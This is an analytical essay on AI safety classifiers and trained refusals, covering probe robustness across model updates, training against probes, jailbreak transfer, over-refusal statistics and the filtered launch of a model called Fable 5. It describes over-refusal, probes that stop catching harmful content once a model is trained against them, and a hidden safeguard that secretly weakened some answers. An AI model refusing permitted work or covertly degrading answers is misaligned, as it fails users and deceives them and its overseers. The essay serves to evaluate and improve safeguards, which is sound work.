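A company might need the separate model because lifting a filter doesn't remove refusals that come from the weights. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from advanced models. If safety training has taught the main model to refuse to write exploits, a vetted tester will still get a refusal with every classifier switched off. Anthropic's arrangement works only because the underlying Mythos 5 model doesn't refuse such requests without the filters.

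OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September after delaying it over its hacking abilities. According to the launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak. The company combines trained refusals with classifiers, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the restriction OpenAI could lift without further training.

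Once a company lifts a filter, it relies more on knowing who its customers are. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* mentions identity verification as one safeguard for partners, and Anthropic keeps Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, as it does for Fable 5. These checks are sensible, but anyone who takes over a vetted account gets the model without the filter.

### When the main model changes

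An unchanged classifier may still work badly with a new main model. Text classifiers are the easier kind to keep because they read only words, which any main model produces. But a new model may produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. For example, Fable 5 can work by itself for longer than any earlier Claude model, so a classifier trained on short chats would have to judge very long records of work. A developer can't always fix this cheaply. Kramár and colleagues found that training their probes on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

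The developer may also need to block more as the model improves. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because the new model could do more scientific work. In one test, it outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The old classifier could have let requests for that kind of help through even while working as designed.

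Probes are much more closely tied to the main model, because they read its activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least that much in 36% of cases for probes that detect harmful requests and 57% for probes that detect private information.

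The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different direction. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that matches the new activations to the old ones on the same texts, without labelled examples. It worked in all 111 cases that needed it, but success only required recovering half the lost AUC or bringing the AUC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a safeguard.

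A probe can also fail in a way that AUC doesn't reveal. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the developer has set a threshold T. The false positive rate is

P(score ≥ T | harmless) = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean blocks 1% of harmless requests. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the probe blocks 15%. The AUC stays the same, because harmful requests score higher by the same amount and the ranking hasn't changed.

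Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost exactly this. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates, which gave 18 comparisons. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no AUC moved by more than 0.0058. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria would have passed every probe.

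Shire and Kim's remedy is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. This brought the false positive rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons from the first half of the study. A developer that controls both the probe and the main model can easily do this before each release.

A developer can also break the isolation by using a probe's scores to train the main model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this training shifted the model's activations until a fixed probe no longer caught harmful content. Continually updated probes could still detect it, but their directions had turned by up to about 90 degrees. A low score from the original probe would therefore not have shown that the content was harmless.

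A classifier can also be connected to the model it guards by shared ancestry, which is less visible. Anthropic makes classifiers from Claude models to guard other Claude models, and both probably learned from much of the same data. If neither recognises a particular kind of harm, keeping their weights separate won't help. There seems to be no good public test of how often this happens. A company could run the same attacks on two equally accurate classifiers, one from the main model's family and one from another. A classifier from another family might still have the same blind spots, though. Yong and Bach found that the excuses one model produced could also overcome refusals in models from another family.

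### Safety adapters

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters, a design between a probe and a separate model. An adapter is a small network that runs beside the main model and reads its activations, usually at many layers. It has its own weights and doesn't change the main model's weights or activations.

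The team at Apple first used adapters as classifiers for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model. The table compares the AUC of their best adapter with that of a simple probe and two separate classifiers.

| Classifier | Extra compute | Hate speech | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers | Invented facts in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate classifier | Under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Simple probe | Under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
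| Best adapter | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate classifier as large as the main model | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The adapter helped most in detecting invented facts, where a classifier probably needs to understand the text well. Its small lead over the large classifier on unsafe requests and answers is less convincing, because Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the best way to train it.

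They also built adapters that change the answer instead of blocking it. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a raw score, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The system mixes the main model's scores z_b with the adapter's scores z_a:

probabilities = softmax(λ z_b + (1 − λ) z_a)

When λ is 1, the user gets the main model's ordinary answer, and lower values give the adapter more influence. In the most successful version, an adapter that works as a classifier leaves λ at 1 unless the request looks unsafe.

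Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open model without explicit safety training. The combination reduced the score on a test of harmful answers by 93%, kept 98% of the model's score on a test of ordinary conversation, and used less than 2% extra compute. Fine-tuning the main model for safety gave the same reduction but kept only 90% of the conversation score.

Adapters leave the main model unchanged, so switching one off restores the original model exactly. A company could in principle use different values of λ for the public and for vetted chemists without training a second main model. But adapters read the main model's activations, so they probably need retraining or realignment after that model is updated, as probes do. The main experiments didn't test this because they kept the main model fixed. They also don't show how well the classifier would resist people trying to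 fool it, and in this design the unprotected model answers any request that fools the classifier.

### Whether filters discourage safety training

A team that trusts its filter may put less work into the main model's own refusals. It has an incentive to do so because safety training takes effort and can reduce the model's other abilities, and a good filter hides the results of neglecting it. There is little public evidence on how often this happens.

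Suppose a filter lets through 5% of the attacks that beat the main model. If 20% of attacks beat the main model, 1% beat the whole system. If later training weakens the model's refusals so that 90% beat it, 4.5% beat the whole system, assuming the filter does equally well on the additional attacks. In a test of 100 attacks, one would succeed before the later training and four or five after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With the filter off, 20 would succeed before and 90 after. Developers should therefore test the main model without its filters after each round of training, and set a separate target for its results.

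Kramár and colleagues give the main reason not to rely on safety training alone: current methods aren't robust enough. But filters fail too, and then only the model's own refusals can stop a harmful answer. Yong and Bach's 50 examples suggest that keeping basic refusals intact need not take much data.

The objection is harder to answer for dual-use work, because offering different levels of access gives developers a reason not to train the model to refuse some requests. A model that firmly refused to write exploits would be of little use to Mythos 5's cyber-defence partners, so Anthropic has to rely more on filters to stop the public from getting the same help. This is reasonable where vetted customers have a legitimate need, but it doesn't justify weak refusals for requests that the model should refuse from any customer, such as how to make a nerve agent for an attack.

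## Over-refusal and lost capability when filtering moves outside the model

Safeguards can make a chatbot less useful in two ways. The chatbot may decline to explain the warning on a bottle of bleach, which is over-refusal: declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Or it may answer every harmless question but do some tasks worse than it did before its safety training. Researchers call this loss of ability the alignment tax, or safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning tasks as

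tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after)

A separate classifier can cause over-refusal, but it can't cause an alignment tax in this sense, because it doesn't change the main model's weights. Supporters of outside filtering hope it will reduce both over-refusal and the alignment tax. If a narrow classifier handles the few requests that could lead to severe harm, the developer no longer has to train the main model to screen every borderline question, and can train it to be more helpful instead.

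Moving filtering outside the model helps only if lighter refusal training preserves capability or reduces over-refusal, and if the classifier's own mistakes don't cancel that gain. To test this directly, researchers would train two copies of one model, one to refuse heavily and the other to refuse lightly with a classifier around it. They would adjust both until attackers got equally many harmful answers from each, then compare exam scores and the number of harmless requests declined. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the question.

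### What refusal training does to reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured a large loss of capability in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, after safety training. They trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. The refusals contained either short, fixed reasoning or long reasoning. The table shows the average score on two maths tests and one science test, and the share of 1,000 other harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

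| Version | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from. The long ones weakened its reasoning much less, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions.

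This is weaker support for moving refusals elsewhere than it seems, because the training method was crude. The training data included no maths or science problems to preserve those skills, and its short, fixed reasoning may have taught the model to reason less on every task. Yong and Bach mixed safety examples with reasoning problems and found no such loss in a smaller model of the same family.

Developers can also limit the loss with better training methods. Each training step moves the weights along a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction of the change. Sun and colleagues calculate one gradient for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

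g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

The remainder is at right angles to the reasoning gradient, so a small enough step along it should barely harm reasoning. Using this method with a mixture of safety and reasoning problems, the team kept a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge at about 74%. A 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 65.5% to 64.8%.

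Sun and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their method effectively eliminates the tax, since the smaller model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that earlier remedies left a slight loss. But careful training probably leaves only a small tax, so avoiding it is a fairly weak reason to move filtering outside the model.

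### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal seems harder to train away. Researchers measure it with collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless requests that look dangerous. Sun and colleagues used XSTest and two similar collections to compare training methods for reasoning models. They scored safety as the average share of safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Safety training | Refused on XSTest | Refused on average, three tests | Safety score |
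|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² | 42% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples added | 10% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Adding harmless examples to the training more than halved SAVeR²'s average over-refusal, but the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response rose from about 1% to 4%. This is the best support here for the hypothesis, because a classifier that caught most of those extra failures would let the developer keep the more helpful version. The team didn't test that version with a classifier.

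The largest commercial models do much better on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six production models in August 2026, logging blocks by the providers' classifiers separately, and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. If these models already answer nearly all such requests, lighter safety training can barely improve their scores on these tests. But newer kinds of request still cause over-refusal. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%.

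### Adding a filter to the same model

Meta measured the other half of the trade, the mistakes that a filter adds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares the company's 405-billion-parameter model with and without Llama Guard 3. For English prompts, the changes relative to the unfiltered model were:

| What the filter checked | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Requests only | −76% | +95% |
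| Answers only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These are relative changes, so a model that wrongly refused 2% of requests would wrongly refuse about 4% with both checks. Checking only the answers removed almost as much harm as checking only the requests, and added about a quarter as many false refusals. This is probably because a question about poisons can look alarming even when the answer is harmless.

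The filter could only add refusals, because the model kept its own. To reduce refusals overall, Meta would also have had to train the main model to refuse less. It may have moved in that direction with the next generation. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta reported fewer refusals on debated political and social topics while advising developers to put guards around the model. But fewer refusals about politics have little to do with a filter for dangerous content, and Meta may simply have wanted a less cautious model.

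Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, went further and trained the main model with its filter in mind. Let t be the probability that an answer is harmful, u its value to the user, and λ the cost of blocking a harmless answer. If harm costs 1, the expected value is

- u − t if the filter shows the answer
- −λ(1 − t) if the filter blocks it

With invented values of u = 0.5, λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, an answer with a 5% chance of being harmful is worth 0.45, and one with a 45% chance is worth 0.05. The filter blocks answers above the threshold, with an expected loss of 0.45 for an answer with a 55% chance of being harmful and 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. Answers near the threshold are therefore worth the least when allowed and lose the most when blocked, so Ball and Haupt rewarded the main model for avoiding them.

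They tested this on four open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Harmfulness fell for all four, while helpfulness rose significantly for two and didn't fall significantly for the other two. When they trained only on the classifier's score, with no reward for helpfulness, the smallest model began to refuse nearly everything.

Coordinating the two safeguards therefore seems useful, but among answers that the filter will block, the reward is higher for plainly harmful ones than for doubtful ones. Ball and Haupt ran all their comparisons with the filter attached, so the results don't show what the trained models would write without it. A main model that depended on its filter in this way could be more dangerous if somebody switched the filter off.

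### Safe completions

OpenAI found a way to reduce refusals inside the main model. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training focuses too much on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's older o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about setting off fireworks, but refused the same question when the wording sounded more suspicious. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses instead on whether the answer is safe.

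The training begins with examples of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the next stage, the model earns a reward of

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Take a dual-use question about a virus, with invented scores. A full laboratory method might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0, while a bare refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so the training favours it over both.

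Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their safety training. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it matched the older method's safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

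Reviewers who didn't know which model had written which answer broadly agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old one's 30% of the time. The rest were ties.

The gain for harmless requests was smaller than these figures suggest. Scores in the automated grading rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a full point. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale, and safety advice or a suitable alternative scores 2 or 3, so politer and more informative refusals account for much of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues describe the gains on harmless and dual-use prompts as small but significant.

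Safe completions still weaken the case for leaving borderline requests to a classifier, because the main model can give the useful part of an answer, while a filter that can only allow or block must treat the answer as a whole. *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that other research has also moved towards explanations and safer alternatives. However, safe completions can be less useful to experts. A virologist who needs the missing details gets a general answer instead, and a test that only counts refusals would record that as a success.

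### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a system handles a million exchanges, of which ten are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, about the share of all traffic that Anthropic's January system would have refused. Then

correct blocks = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

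false alarms = 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500

When ten of a million exchanges are harmful, only 9.5 of the classifier's roughly 510 blocks are correct, or 1.9%, although it passes 99.95% of harmless exchanges. If 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier would make 950 correct blocks and about 500 mistaken ones, so 66% of its blocks would be correct. With only ten harmful exchanges, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for half the blocks to be correct.

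Even with about 53 false alarms for each correct block, the classifier is worth using if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding 53 interruptions. That is easily true of help with a nerve agent but not of help with a rude joke. This is a good reason to limit such a classifier to severe harms, as the hypothesis proposes, and to use a fallback where possible, since a weaker answer is better for the user than none.

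The average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one subject. If 10,000 of the million exchanges concern biology and all the false alarms occur there, the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of biology exchanges and no others.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with an arrangement close to the one the hypothesis describes. The model's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, reports that the main model rarely refused harmless requests in tests on the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Separate classifiers covered the riskiest subjects, with a wide safety margin.

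The filters sometimes reacted to harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch, though it soon got a normal answer. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports from programmers, including one from someone who couldn't get help editing a résumé for an application security architect. These are individual complaints, so they show what kinds of mistakes occurred but not how common they were.

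Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. It's tempting to compare this with the 0.05% refusal rate of the January system and conclude that Fable 5 blocked a hundred times as much. But one figure counts sessions and the other counts exchanges, and a session can contain many exchanges. If each request has the same independent chance q of a fallback, the chance of at least one in a session of n requests is

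1 − (1 − q)^n

The table shows what q would have to be for exactly 5% of sessions to include a fallback.

| Requests in each session | Chance of a fallback per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

So, with sessions of 100 requests, the two figures could describe the same rate. But real fallbacks don't occur independently, since a biologist may get one for almost every question and a novelist may get none. If 5% of equally long sessions were about biology and every request in them fell back, the request rate would also be 5%. Anthropic's figure is compatible with any request rate in this range, and it includes correct blocks as well as false positives. The two classifiers also covered different subjects, so even matching request rates wouldn't show that they were equally accurate.

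### Evaluators and the missing answers

The classifiers also made it hard for outsiders to measure Fable 5. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators could either try to test Fable 5 alone and lose the questions it wouldn't answer, or test the product as customers received it, with Opus 4.8 giving some of the answers.

A model's score can depend heavily on how testers count blocked questions. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, gave Fable 5 a score of 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, second on its list, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When Vals AI counted blocked questions as failures, the score fell to 55.6%, in 94th place. If Fable 5's own answers were the same in both calculations, the classifiers must have blocked at least about 38% of these science questions. But on Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave almost the same result,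 75.1% and 74.9%, because few of the tasks involved a restricted subject.

Other evaluators found rates between these extremes. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The second group of tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap.

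Evaluators who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search separate log entries to find out which model had answered. The hidden weakening of answers, which Anthropic abandoned soon after launch, would have left them no such record to check. ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions because Anthropic retained data for 30 days.

The score with fallbacks is more useful for choosing a product, but it should be broken down by subject, because a programmer and a toxicologist were buying quite different products under the same name. Neither score is enough to judge how dangerous the underlying model is, because the classifiers hide the abilities that matter most.

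### Where the cost goes

Outside filtering mostly shifts the drawbacks of safety measures by concentrating over-refusal among people who work near a restricted subject. They may be worse off than with a main model that tries to give a safe partial answer. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, a refusal rate that a company probably wouldn't train into the main model on purpose. Outside filtering does protect the main model's general abilities, but careful training can preserve most of those anyway.

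Over-refusal does become easier to adjust when the filter is separate from the model. With Llama Guard 3, a developer can switch individual categories of harm on or off. After the August biology revision, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Over-refusal is also easier to measure, at least for the developer, when an outside classifier does the blocking. With trained refusals, someone has to decide which answers count as refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier can't do this job, because it correctly labels a needless refusal as safe content. The paper instead searches for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals worded in other ways. When an outside classifier blocks a request, the system can log the event, and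 the developer can send the same request to the unfiltered model to see what the user would have received.

A log of blocked requests doesn't show which blocks were mistakes, and the answer depends on who defines a mistake. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Harmless requests inside the safety margin don't count, because the company meant to block them. A developer using this definition could therefore report fewer false positives while blocking as many harmless requests as before. A fairer report would give the share of all harmless requests blocked, separately for biologists, security workers and everyone else.

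## Written classifier policies and values held in the weights

To judge whether a classifier blocked something by mistake, people need to know which rule it should have followed. Supporters of separate classifiers argue that a developer can write this rule down and let others check whether the classifier follows it, whereas nobody can read a rule off the main model's weights. But developers write rules for main models too, and checking a safeguard requires more than reading its rule.

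An audit here means checking four things:

- the written rule, which sets out what the classifier should block
- the labelled examples from which the classifier learned the rule
- the recorded decisions, including which version of the classifier made them
- the measured error rates, both false positives and false negatives

A safeguard is auditable to the extent that people outside the company can check all four and find where they disagree.

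### One request and four categories

When it restored Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a rule for the model's cybersecurity classifiers. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
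| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Suppose the owner of a small online shop pastes in the code for her login page and asks Fable 5 to find any security flaws. Because she is asking it to find unknown flaws rather than fix known ones, the request belongs in one of the two dual-use categories. The category depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaws. The classifier can't look that up, so it has to estimate from the text how hard the flaws are to find. To check that estimate, an auditor would have to give the same code to several other models.

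The right category can also change when a competitor releases a better model, even though the code and the request stay the same. Anthropic gives a similar example in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have scored as severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

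Small changes to the shop owner's request move it to other categories. If she asks for help fixing a flaw that a scanner has already reported, the request is benign. If she wants code that uses the flaw to log in without a password, it's high-risk, even though she owns the site. Anthropic says that legitimate work of this kind differs from an attack in who is doing it and with whose permission, which the text of a request can rarely prove. If she asks how to remove the evidence from the server's logs, the request is prohibited.

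The published rule doesn't determine whether a given low-risk request should be blocked. Anthropic intends to allow many of these requests and block a large fraction, so an auditor couldn't call either result an error. An auditor could at most check the overall share blocked, and Anthropic gives no target for it.

The rule has also changed since July. Under the looser rule that Anthropic adopted for Fable 5.1, the shop owner's original request should pass. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule applied on the day of each decision.

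### Examples, records and error rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes how the company made the training examples for its cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic collected exchanges that broke the rule, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added attacks from its own automated attackers. It also gave more weight to long tasks that the model carries out alone, because these make widespread abuse possible.

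An auditor with access to the examples could label a sample without seeing Anthropic's labels, then compare the two sets of labels. Disagreements would reveal either wrong labels or an unclear rule. Publishing the examples would show attackers what the classifier has learned to catch, so Anthropic has a good reason to share them only in confidence.

Recorded decisions are easier to share with the people they affect. Fable 5's users already get a notice after a fallback, and developers building on the model also get a category for each refusal. A full audit record would add the text, the score, the threshold and the classifier version.

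These records help much more with false positives than with false negatives. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, the classifier blocked about 510 and missed half a harmful exchange on average. A few people could read all the blocked exchanges and count the mistakes, but they would have to read about two million allowed exchanges to find one miss. Developers therefore measure false negatives with prepared tests in which every request is harmful.

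In one test, Anthropic asked the model to build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate of 0.7%, but only after an average of 27 turns, or steps of the model's work. For long tasks, an error rate should therefore come with a measure of how far the model gets before the classifier stops it.

### Classifiers that read the policy

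Most classifiers are trained without the written policy they enforce. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and has to infer the policy from what the unsafe ones have in common. If the examples are wrong, the classifier will be wrong too, however clear the policy is.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a developer's written policy each time they classify a piece of text. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. A gaming forum, for instance, could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating and edit it the next day without retraining anything.

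The company first built an internal version, called Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching experts' judgments about its policies. The company often launches a new product with a strict policy and adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models on three tests.

| Model | Every policy right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
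|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first test looks worse than it is. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all of them. If a model has the same independent chance a of being right under each of k policies, its score is

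a^k

With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time under each would score 0.86^5, or about 47%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on one policy from the 46.3% figure.

The other two columns use F1, a common measure that combines two kinds of success. Precision, P, is the share of flagged texts that really break the policy, and recall, R, is the share of violations that the model flags. Then

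F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 83% means that 17% of the flags are wrong and the model misses 17% of the violations. That may be good enough for sorting forum posts for human review, but it would be poor for automatically blocking help with weapons.

Reading a policy also takes a lot of compute. In some launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else (16/84). To limit this, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts Safety Reasoner reads. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the written policy.

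A reviewer can use the written reasoning to find likely mistakes and unclear wording in the policy, but the reasoning doesn't prove what produced the verdict. OpenAI warns that it may include invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy.

A model that reads instructions may also follow the wrong ones. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the smaller model break its main instructions. The model followed them 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it came from. The test used the model as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, so the result may not apply to classification. However, the classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested for the bomb study had the same weakness.

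### Published rules for main models

Main models have published rules as well. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Anthropic also calls the rules for its classifiers a constitution, but they are separate from Claude's. Anthropic trained the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 towards the values in Claude's constitution. OpenAI teaches its main reasoning models its safety policies directly and trains them to reason about what is safe, a method it calls deliberative alignment. A main model trained like this may apply a policy much as gpt-oss-safeguard does.

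A better way to distinguish safeguards is by whether the developer can measure how well each one follows its rule, separately from the rest of the system, and trace a particular refusal to a particular decision. It is a mistake to divide them into written rules outside the model and unwritten values inside it.

Developers can measure a main model's compliance by switching the classifiers off. Anthropic tested a model this way on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the classifiers, 97.09% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, and the model declined 0.03% of harmless requests. With the classifiers on, the figures were 96.94% and 0.01%. The differences are within the margins of error, probably because most of the requests had little to do with the subjects the new classifiers cover. Anthropic also evaluates how well the model adheres to Claude's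 constitution as a whole.

These measurements are harder to make than a classifier's error rates. A tester can compare a classifier's score with a label, but somebody has to judge whether a main model's answer would help someone cause the harm. The model may also answer the same request differently the next time. Claude's constitution covers far more behaviour than a rule about cybersecurity, so any set of test prompts covers a smaller part of it.

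Classifiers have a clearer advantage in tracing decisions. If one blocks the shop owner's request, Anthropic can find out which classifier fired and rerun the request without it, whereas engineers have no separate part to remove when the main model refuses.

However, a main model can give the user a much better explanation than a category label. Anthropic's reviewers noted that Mythos 5 often based its refusals on the law, past cases or the practical problems with a plan. In one test, a user wanted to infer people's ethnicity from identity photos and apply different fraud checks to different groups. The model declined, explaining that the design would be illegal in major jurisdictions, easy for fraudsters to exploit and ineffective. A user can learn from these reasons or dispute them. But like gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning, the explanation may not describe what caused the decision.

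### What a written rule leaves out

Tracing a block to a classifier doesn't explain why the classifier fired. Fable 5's cybersecurity system combines an activation probe with a trained language model, whose weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other language model. An auditor can change one word of a request and see whether the classifier's decision changes, but this test doesn't show why.

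The published rule may also differ from the one the developer used in training. Anthropic describes its four categories as the classifiers' current intended behaviour and warns that this may change. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August, it explained how it had rewritten the rules but didn't publish their text.

There is some evidence that the cybersecurity list is incomplete. ProgramBench, a programming test, requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5 on this test, and Anthropic confirms in the system card that its classifiers block such tasks. Yet none of the four published categories mentions them, and the list puts a related task, reverse engineering malware, under benign use. Anthropic may have changed the rule between June and July, or it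 may have meant the list only as examples. Either way, a programmer could not have predicted the block from the list.

A classifier can also misapply a clear rule. The classifier that Anthropic retrained in June flagged more harmless debugging requests than before, even though debugging is on the benign list.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that users couldn't audit at all. It secretly weakened some answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card's original paragraph on this safeguard, which Anthropic has since replaced. The system would change the prompt, adjust the model's activations as it ran, or add a small set of specially trained weights.

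Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, although it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It hid the restriction because it wanted to stop the people most willing to break its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a later statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

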